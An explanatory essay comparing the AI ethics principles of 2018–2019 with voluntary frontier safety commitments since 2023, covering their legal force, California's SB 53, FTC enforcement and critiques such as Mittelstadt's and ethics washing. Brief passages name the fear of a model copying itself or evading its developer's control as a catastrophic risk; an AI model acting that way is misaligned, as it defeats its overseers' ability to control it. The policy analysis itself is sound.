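# The AI ethics principles of 2018–2019 as a forecast for voluntary frontier safety commitments

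## Two rounds of promises about AI, and what makes a promise binding

Voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are public promises that an organisation makes, without being legally required to, about how it will build, test and use AI systems. They have come in two rounds. In 2018 and 2019, companies, governments and many other bodies published ethics principles, which were short statements of values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. From 2023, the developers of frontier models (general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their day) made a new set of promises, the frontier commitments, about testing, safeguards and disclosure. Critics of the ethics principles complained that organisations faced no consequences for ignoring them, and the frontier commitments have raised the same doubt from the start.

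Almost anyone with an interest in AI could write ethics principles, and many did. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; the rest came from universities, charities, professional societies, international organisations, one federation of unions and one political party. Twenty-seven documents addressed several groups at once, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and 13 addressed nobody in particular. The principles mostly concerned harms that automated decisions do to individuals: bias, loss of privacy, and opacity, where a person cannot find out why a system decided as it did.

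Fewer organizations made the frontier commitments than issued ethics principles, and they made them to a more definite audience. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says they would test their most powerful new models for, among other things, help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to copy themselves. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf went further. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced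 in the policy archive AGORA, each company agreed to publish a safety framework (a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks) and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within set limits.

Two fears motivated these texts, that someone will use a model to kill on a large scale and that a model will escape its developer's control. California's legislators later addressed both in law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the state's frontier AI statute, lists help with making a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and a model's evasion of its developer or user. The two rounds overlap somewhat in subject. The companies that went to the White House in 2023 also made promises about discrimination and privacy, and the 84 earlier documents include a report on the malicious use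 of AI.

The change of subject affects enforcement. When a biased hiring program rejects an applicant, the victim may complain, often under an older law on discrimination or data protection. A company that skips a test for weapons knowledge leaves no victim, and outsiders may never learn of the omission unless a catastrophe follows. Compensation would then be of limited use. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A frontier commitment therefore needs some binding force before any harm occurs, and someone outside the company has to be able to check what it does.

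The Seoul commitments do have one advantage over the ethics principles, which is that it is easier to tell when a company has broken them. Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers of ethics principles differed widely over what the same words meant and how to put them into practice. The companies at Seoul agreed to set risk limits and agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

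Observers disagreed from the start about how new the second round was. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) counted the White House commitments among the many guidelines that lack adequate governance mechanisms and so invite suspicion of whitewashing. In *Collaborative AI Governance Arrives at the White House*, Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, also saw a resemblance to earlier corporate principles but took the deal as evidence that principles can turn into practical steps. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, doubted that regulation was sure to follow, since the commitments might either help bring it about or block it.

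*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rated the frontier commitments lowest in its sample for institutional design. Companies revise them unilaterally and do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. The study also reports that these companies invested more in safety than any law required. Both findings can be true, since a company may do a good deal that nobody could force it to do. If the frontier commitments become expensive to keep, they may fail as the ethics principles did, unless someone can enforce them in ways that the first round did not allow.

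### Five ways a promise can bind

Both rounds began as soft law, meaning written norms that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Soft law is quick to write, easy to amend and easy to apply across borders, which helps explain why there is so much of it. Gutierrez and Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, counted 634 soft-law AI programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90 per cent of them from the last three years of that period. Only about 30 per cent publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism. But such norms may still bind indirectly, and a legislature can later make them directly enforceable. The five ways of binding described below run from weakest to strongest in legal force.

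Reputation is the weakest tie. A company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of governments. On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. CBS News reported it under the headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, and "morally binding" describes this kind of tie exactly. Reputation constrains a company more when outsiders can measure its conduct, so *Soft law 2.0*, a second account of the 634 programmes, recommends independent certification, rankings and monitoring. Fear of something worse also helps. Video game publishers, for example, set up their own age ratings to keep the government out. But reputation is relative. If one developer lowers its standards, its rivals face market pressure to follow, and once they all have, none looks worse than the others.

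A company can also bind itself through internal procedures that make named people responsible for keeping a promise, so that breaking it means overruling them. Anthropic has an anonymous channel through which employees can report suspected violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can also elect directors to its board. Such procedures help detect careless breaches and make it harder to break a promise quietly. They offer less protection against a decision by the company's leaders, because the company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The Seoul commitments expressly allow such changes if the company explains them publicly.

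Companies can be held liable for promises that mislead consumers or investors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break promises to consumers, and the states have nearly identical powers. After the White House announcement of 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that these powers covered the new commitments. Senior officials of each company had affirmed the commitments in public, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. At least some of the commitments, such as the one to test for listed risks, were specific enough to break. Others were not, and the firm conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left wiggle room. Still, the FTC judges a statement by the net impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, so careful drafting protects a company less than it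 would in a contract dispute.

The agency has since applied the idea to AI companies. It warned them that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports. In 2026 it proposed to treat a company as creating an expectation among consumers when it claims that its system gives accurate or objective answers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026). States have begun to sue as well. In June 2026 Florida accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT while marketing it aggressively (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

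Investors can also sue under US securities law over material misstatements in a prospectus, but this may do little for safety. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 includes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a shareholder who has read it will find it hard to claim to have been misled about those risks. Consumer law has a similar limit. It targets deception, so a company that openly withdraws a promise has a good defence for what it does afterwards. The people an AI-assisted weapon would kill also might not be the company's customers.

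A statute that makes a company follow its own published policy is stronger still. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company still picks the thresholds and safeguards, but the state can penalise it for departing from them whether or not any consumer relied on the promise. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the relevant wording "ambiguous". Before SB 53 the dispute would have been about embarrassment, but it now concerns a possible breach of the law, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's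 new AI safety law*). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, still thought the law requires little, because a company may choose its plan and change it as needed.

At the strong end, a statute sets the rule, and a company cannot loosen its duty by editing a policy. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class defined by high-impact capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Developers cannot change this threshold. However, legislators must know what to require and keep the rule current as the technology changes, and this difficulty made soft law attractive in the first place.

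### Voluntary and enforceable

A promise can be both voluntary and enforceable, though public argument often treats the two as opposites. It is voluntary if nobody compelled the company to make it, and enforceable if somebody can impose a consequence for breaking it. Nobody has to sign a lease, for example, but a tenant who signs one owes the rent. In a closer case, from data protection, American firms could choose to join Safe Harbor, and later its successor Privacy Shield, to bring personal data over from the European Union. Kelley Drye could still point to numerous FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with these programmes. Most of the agency's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the legal theory behind them less often than the number of cases suggests.

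Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through American negligence law. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo. The boat had no working radio receiver, and neither did most others, but the court held its owner at fault because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. Courts therefore consider what was reasonable as well as what was usual, and a published standard is some evidence of what is reasonable. But the precedent supports a narrower claim than theirs. It allows a court to demand more than industry custom without obliging it to adopt any particular standard, and nobody can sue for negligence until someone has been harmed.

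An enforceable promise may still go unenforced. When Fortune asked about the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that an investigation existed.

One company can make promises of both kinds at once. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond what regulation requires or differ from it. On that division, the law requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework, but not a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The law may still apply to such a promise in another way, because SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document, unless the statement was reasonable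 and in good faith. California might therefore be able to penalise Anthropic for falsely claiming to have kept a voluntary promise, even though it could not force the company to keep it.

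## The ethics principles of 2018 and 2019

No single event set off the wave of ethics principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 of the best-known documents, going back to a US government report from 2016 and the Asilomar AI Principles, published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks. New documents then began to appear more often. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard survey of them, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about "a new set of AI principles every other day".

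Several controversies of that spring added to the demand. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users to target them with political messages. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) acknowledges that the case was only loosely about AI, but calls it the most infamous example of manipulation through personal data and argues that AI would make such targeting more effective. Research on bias concerned AI more directly. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for recognising gender in photographs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, against less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Jobin and colleagues list bias among the fears then prominent in the press and the research literature, along with lost jobs, malicious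 use and systems for which nobody could be held accountable. They describe governments' expert committees, and the principles that followed, as a response to those fears.

### Google's AI Principles, June 2018

Google's principles arose from a dispute over Project Maven, a US military programme for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Pichai published the principles on 7 June, days after Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract (Associated Press, *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance*, Daily Sabah, 2018).

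Google set seven objectives for its AI applications. Each application should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses consistent with the other objectives. Most of the wording left room for judgement. On bias, for example, Google promised to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people" and noted that distinguishing fair from unfair bias is not always simple.

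The company also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of international norms;
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law.

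These exclusions were narrower than they looked. Google immediately qualified its promise about overall harm by saying it would still proceed with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The promises about surveillance and human rights depended on outside norms that Google did not identify. Only the promise about weapons described a recognisable class of product, and it is unclear whether even that would have ruled out Project Maven. The principal purpose of software that sorts drone footage is not to injure people, although a critic could argue that it directly facilitates injury. Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

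Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It did not name anyone who would decide whether a project met them, or provide for outside monitoring or penalties. It also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons.

### The EU expert group's guidelines, April 2019

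The European Commission worked more slowly and more openly. In 2018 it appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines, then policy and investment recommendations. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

The draft had ten requirements for such a system, and the final version has seven, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

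1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the data are of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason have access to them.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and its operators can trace its decisions and explain them in terms suited to the person concerned.
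5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider future generations and other living beings.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

An assessment list turned these requirements into questions for developers and users of AI. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. In July 2020 the group published the final version as a self-assessment checklist.

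In *No red lines*, Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta, two journalists who interviewed members of the group, found the guidelines more concrete than earlier voluntary codes. They cite the instruction to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before developing it, and the demand for an explanation whenever a system has a decisive impact on someone's life. They also note that an organisation that ignores the guidelines faces no legal consequences. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the group had openly described the text as not legally binding and promised a mechanism through which organisations could formally endorse the guidelines if they wished.

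### The dispute over red lines

One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, publicly objected to how it had reached its text. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. By Metzinger's account, the group's many industry representatives then pressed to remove the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. It refers instead to concerns and to tensions between principles, which organisations should weigh and document.

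Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, supports this account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, made sure that the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the published account comes from the losing side. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) repeats the charge of industry pressure, but it also relies on what members said. The timing is less clear than their account suggests, because the group had adopted some of the softer wording before it consulted anyone outside. In the public draft of December 2018, it already advised readers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern".

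The group's composition makes the charge plausible. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among the 52. Klöver and Fanta include lobbying associations and count 26 members from industry, half the group. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group.

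Academics, rather than industry, were behind one of the deletions. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including the possibility that AI systems become intelligent enough to act independently or develop consciousness. Metzinger thought such outcomes very unlikely but worth attention. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members considered superintelligence a possible long-term risk and that many others considered it unrealistic. The Swedish academic Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines without success, expressed his disappointment in a blog post the day after publication, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

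In its draft, the group explained why it avoided fixed rules, arguing that no code can replace ethical reasoning, which must consider details that general guidelines cannot capture. A system that recommends songs does not need the same treatment as one that recommends a critical medical procedure. Good aims can also conflict. Openness about a system may help people misuse it, and correcting bias may require personal data that privacy rules protect. The guidelines were also not meant to replace regulation, which the group would address in its second document.

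This is a good case for flexible guidance on most uses of AI, but it does not show that every use is negotiable. A government could weigh privacy against fairness in a medical system and still refuse to score its citizens. Metzinger similarly wrote in his slides that in some situations no ethically acceptable trade-off may exist. He expected that only the next European Commission would be able to draw red lines, and its 2021 proposal for the AI Act did include bans on social scoring and, with exceptions, on some biometric identification.

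Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing", which he defined as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. This is a claim about motive, and the deletion of two terms does not prove it. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject, and said the United States and China had nothing comparable.

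### The OECD and Beijing principles, May 2019

Within weeks of that op-ed, governments and Chinese institutions had published their own texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 36 members were mostly high-income countries, adopted its Principles on AI in May 2019, after preparatory work by an expert group. The document contains five principles for organisations and individuals that develop or operate AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on topics such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

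The OECD principles matter mostly because so many governments backed them. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, record that the Trump administration endorsed them, as did six countries outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June 2019 G20 ministers agreed on principles derived from them. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the principles gained at least nominal support from governments that had taken no part in adopting them. The G20 described its version as non-binding. The OECD's text is a recommendation, which carries political weight but no legal penalty. It assigned monitoring to an OECD committee, which had to report on implementation within five years. The committee could embarrass a government that did nothing, but it had no power over companies. The OECD revised the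 text in 2024.

Also in May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the Beijing AI Principles together with leading Chinese universities, research institutes and companies. Hagendorff notes that the Ministry of Science and Technology backed them. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. Under them, developers should serve humanity, control risks and make systems fairer and more transparent. Users should receive enough information to consent, and governments and companies should cooperate to avoid a malicious AI race. The issuers also encouraged research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and of superintelligence. They asked for more detailed guidelines in particular fields and for revision as the technology changed, but they appointed no monitor and set no penalties.

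Hagendorff's comparison shows that a list of topics reveals little about a document, because a short text can name many issues without explaining how to address them. The Beijing principles cover 12 of the issues he looked for in 766 words. The OECD's text also covers 12, in 3,249 words, and the EU group's covers nine in 16,546 words.

### What the authors hoped for

The issuers had different hopes for these principles, and few expected them to work as rules do. Google came closest, describing its principles as standards that would govern its products. The EU group mainly hoped to create trust, because people who distrusted AI would not use it and Europe would then lose the economic and social benefits. Its members wrote of "responsible competitiveness" and a distinctive European brand of AI, and they called the guidelines a starting point for debate. The OECD also wanted to encourage innovation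 and trust, and the issuers in Beijing hoped for AI that would benefit humankind and nature.

Metzinger attacked the aim of trust, arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that an untrustworthy company or government will use reliable AI to behave unethically more effectively. Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector documents tended to stress the importance of trust in AI, while a smaller number of the documents they reviewed warned that trust might weaken scrutiny of the companies that make AI.

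### Three surveys of the principles

By 2019 there were enough documents for researchers to study whether they agreed. The main evidence comes from three surveys that used different methods. Jobin and colleagues searched as widely as they could, coded the text of 84 documents and grouped related words under 11 values, so that "transparency" also includes explainability and disclosure. Hagendorff left out national documents, texts on a single aspect of AI and most corporate policies, except those that media coverage had made well known. He counted an issue only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, with an exception for very short texts. The final version of his survey, from 2020, covers 22 documents, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) gives its results. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, chose 36 prominent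 documents and sorted their contents into eight themes.

| Value | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 73% | 94% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 77% | 97% |
| Safety or avoidance of harm | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 82% | 97% |
| Common good or human values | 49% | 73% | 69% |
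| Human control or oversight | not separate | 54% | 69% |
| Solidarity | 7% | 50% | not separate |

All three surveys found the same few values near the top, which is fair evidence of a shared vocabulary, but the percentages depend heavily on method. Privacy appears in nearly every document that Fjeld and colleagues chose but in little more than half of the larger collection by Jobin and colleagues, probably because that collection includes specialised texts, such as a statement on radiology and a guide to designing chatbots. The gap on solidarity arises partly because Hagendorff combined solidarity with inclusion, whereas Jobin and colleagues counted inclusion as part of justice.

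The agreement also came from a narrower group of countries than the number of documents suggests. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own. Hagendorff argues that the documents also overlap because the most popular values, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, are those for which engineers already had technical remedies or were developing them. Almost all the guidelines in his sample suggest that technical solutions exist, but only two of the 21 in his first version give any technical explanation, and they give little.

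Jobin and colleagues found that documents endorsing the same principles often disagreed about what those principles required. Issuers who favoured transparency wanted organisations to disclose different things, from source code to the limitations of a system to the amount of money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Various documents named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry as responsible for harm, but few defined responsibility. Some demands were also hard to reconcile, since larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias but conflict with giving people more control over their own data. The documents did not make clear which principle should prevail in a conflict or who should enforce any of them. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, soon based a broader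 critique on this lack of real agreement behind the shared wording.

Almost none of the guidelines discussed catastrophic risk, the main subject of the later frontier commitments. Two exceptions in Hagendorff's sample were OpenAI's charter, which is about the safe development of AGI, and the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against existential risks. His report that none of the guidelines discussed a malevolent AGI or threats to human existence is therefore too strong. He explained the absence by saying that computer scientists had written most of the guidelines, and that real experts generally found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd".

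## Why critics said the principles would not change conduct

By the end of 2019 critics had two main complaints about the ethics principles. The first was that AI developers worked under no professional or legal arrangements that would put the principles into effect, even if their employers had adopted them sincerely. The second was that companies and governments were using ethics to postpone or avoid law. Evidence for one complaint does little to support the other, because principles adopted sincerely may change nothing, and a company may end up constrained by principles it adopted cynically.

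### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave the fullest version of the practical complaint. He began by noting that the AI principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The EU expert group had based its guidelines on a similar set. This approach, called principlism, has shaped medical teaching, health policy and clinical decisions. Mittelstadt argued that it could do so because medicine had four things that AI development lacked. When the Oxford Internet Institute announced the paper in *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), he said that "a simple copy and paste" of principles from medicine would not be enough.

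Doctors disagree about what health is, but they and their patients broadly share an aim. Professional codes and regulation back that aim with fiduciary duties, which require doctors to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. The company that builds a program for sentencing offenders, the court that uses it and the defendant may all want different things, and the company owes its fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Mittelstadt anticipated the objection that hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits, and replied that strict regulation stops these pressures from overriding patients' welfare. He concedes a good deal here, because his reply makes medicine's common aim depend partly on law, which he lists as a separate condition.

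Medicine also has detailed norms, developed over a long professional history. The American Medical Association's code contains opinions and standards on many practices, so a doctor's conduct can be compared with them when a patient alleges negligence. The two large computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, have codes too, but Mittelstadt found them short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms. He doubted that anyone could easily write better ones. Developers come from many disciplines and work in large teams, often across several countries. They may never see the people their systems affect, and a fault can rarely be traced to one person's decision.

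His third condition is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. In medicine, ethics committees assess difficult cases and hospitals turn principles into policies. Doctors rely on these policies and on precedents from similar cases, and seldom reason from the principles. AI developers had methods for bringing values into design, such as consulting the people whom a system would affect, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities. These methods take time and money, and they do not guarantee that the finished product will have the intended values. Developers who agree on "fairness" must also make several decisions to turn it into a software requirement, and people may reasonably dispute each one because agreement on the word does not justify any of them.

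The last condition is legal and professional accountability. Patients can sue a doctor for malpractice, and a medical board can revoke the doctor's licence. The ACM can only expel a member, who can keep working because software developers in most countries need no licence. Outside a few areas such as data protection, Mittelstadt found no comparable sanctions in AI development. Fear for a company's reputation lasts only as long as the public pays attention. Protests by Google's staff gave him some hope, but he thought people should not have to rely on employees who risk their careers. Later arguments about auditors and whistleblowers at frontier companies also concern this kind of accountability.

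Mittelstadt proposed five remedies. Organizations that issue principles should explain how they expect the principles to take effect, and back them with binding accountability structures, documentation and independent audits. Companies should let researchers study real systems, so that case studies can build up precedents. Governments might license the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. Ethicists should examine businesses as well as individual professionals. Everyone involved should treat ethics as a continuing process, without expecting technical fixes to settle old political disputes. He also listed questions to ask about any set of principles, including "How will you know I am following it?" and "What happens if I fail to follow it?"

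Mittelstadt's licensing proposal doesn't fit well with the rest of his argument. Licensing holds individuals accountable, but he held that responsibility for an AI system is spread across a team and that the employer's business model may be the real problem. He also acknowledged that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress. Audits and binding duties on companies better address the problems he identified.

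Mittelstadt showed that medicine has institutions that AI development lacked. He did not measure whether developers whose employers had adopted principles behaved differently from others. He inferred that principles would achieve little by comparing two fields that differ in many more than four ways.

### How medicine's principles gained force

A critic in 1860 could also have made most of the complaints about medicine that Mittelstadt makes about AI. By his account, the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code on human experiments came a century later, after the atrocities of Nazi doctors. The Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects in the United States, dates from 1978.

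Much of the pressure came from outside the medical profession. After American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in their judgment on the Nazi doctors, the US Public Health Service still continued its Tuskegee study for another 25 years, leaving Black men with syphilis untreated. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. In this case a statute led to the principles, whereas supporters of AI principles hoped that principles would lead to statutes. Licensing and malpractice liability also depend on legislatures and courts.

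This history supports the claim in Mittelstadt's title. The doctors at Tuskegee belonged to an old profession with a common aim and a written code, and neither protected their subjects. But the history also weakens the contrast between medicine and AI, because people had to build the medical institutions he admired and could build similar ones for AI. Mittelstadt allowed for this, although he thought it would be hard. The major reforms in medicine followed scandals and came largely from people with power over doctors, so the history does not show that AI principles only needed time.

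### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code changes developers' decisions. The ACM describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision-making, and in 2018 updated it for the first time since 1992. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, most of whom were over 40, and asked each participant to imagine having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. They told 90 participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 78 that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

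Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers adapted most of these from posts on a programmers' forum and from an earlier study of business ethics. The topics included user data collection, honesty to customers and the duty to report wrongdoing. Two vignettes resembled recent scandals: an engineer taking self-driving car code from Waymo, and Volkswagen using software to cheat emissions tests.

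Among both students and professionals, McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between those who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not. On the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. The finding did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description.

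A null result of this kind rules out less than it may seem to:

- The samples were small. On a vignette that divided the professionals evenly, the code would have had to shift their answers by roughly 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Allowing for 11 separate tests raises that figure.
- Some vignettes left little room for improvement. Only one of the 63 students chose to take the Waymo-like code home.
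- The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal, and any effect common to both would not show up.
- Participants reported what they would do in imaginary cases. They had no manager pressing them to ship a product, but also no colleagues who took the code seriously and no penalty for ignoring it.

The experiment is therefore evidence against a large, immediate effect from reading a code, but it did not test what happens when an employer teaches and enforces one for years. Emerson Murphy-Hill said only that the team was "unable to find any effect" in a release from his university, NC State (2018). Mittelstadt went further and cited the study as showing little effect on developers' day-to-day decisions, although the study did not observe those decisions.

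Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt relies on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found that a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation makes it part of its culture and actively enforces it. The meta-analysis is better evidence for his argument than the ACM experiment, but it concerns workplaces in general, and organisations that enforce their codes may be better run in other ways.

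An incidental finding of the experiment was that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards had agreed to build the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Those who follow the news may simply be more cautious, but the researchers suggested that helping developers connect their own decisions with notorious cases might influence them more than a code does. Medicine's reforms also drew on notorious cases, and Mittelstadt's second remedy would give AI developers cases of their own to learn from.

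### The charge of ethics washing

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traced the term "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018, just before Google published its principles. Wagner argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate were treating ethics as the easy option, and that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'".

Wagner's first example was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly stressed at a conference how ethically the company behaved. Yet DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that. His second example was the European Commission, which had announced that its AI guidelines would build on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not just call for those rights to be implemented.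 He argued that rewriting them as ethical guidance turned them into "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could claim in court and which the Commission would make binding only after enough well-publicised violations.

The DeepMind case supports Wagner's point that talk of ethics can distract from a legal failure. His point about the Charter is weaker, because the Charter mainly binds public authorities and guidelines could at least extend its values to private companies. Metzinger, who was otherwise harsher about the guidelines, called their legal anchoring in European values "excellent", in a passage that Haggstrom quotes.

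Wagner did not reject ethical frameworks altogether. He proposed six minimum criteria for a serious one:

1. Everyone with a relevant stake takes part early and regularly.
2. There is a mechanism for independent oversight from outside.
3. The organisation explains how and why it took its decisions.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those values over others.
5. Ethics does not replace fundamental or human rights.
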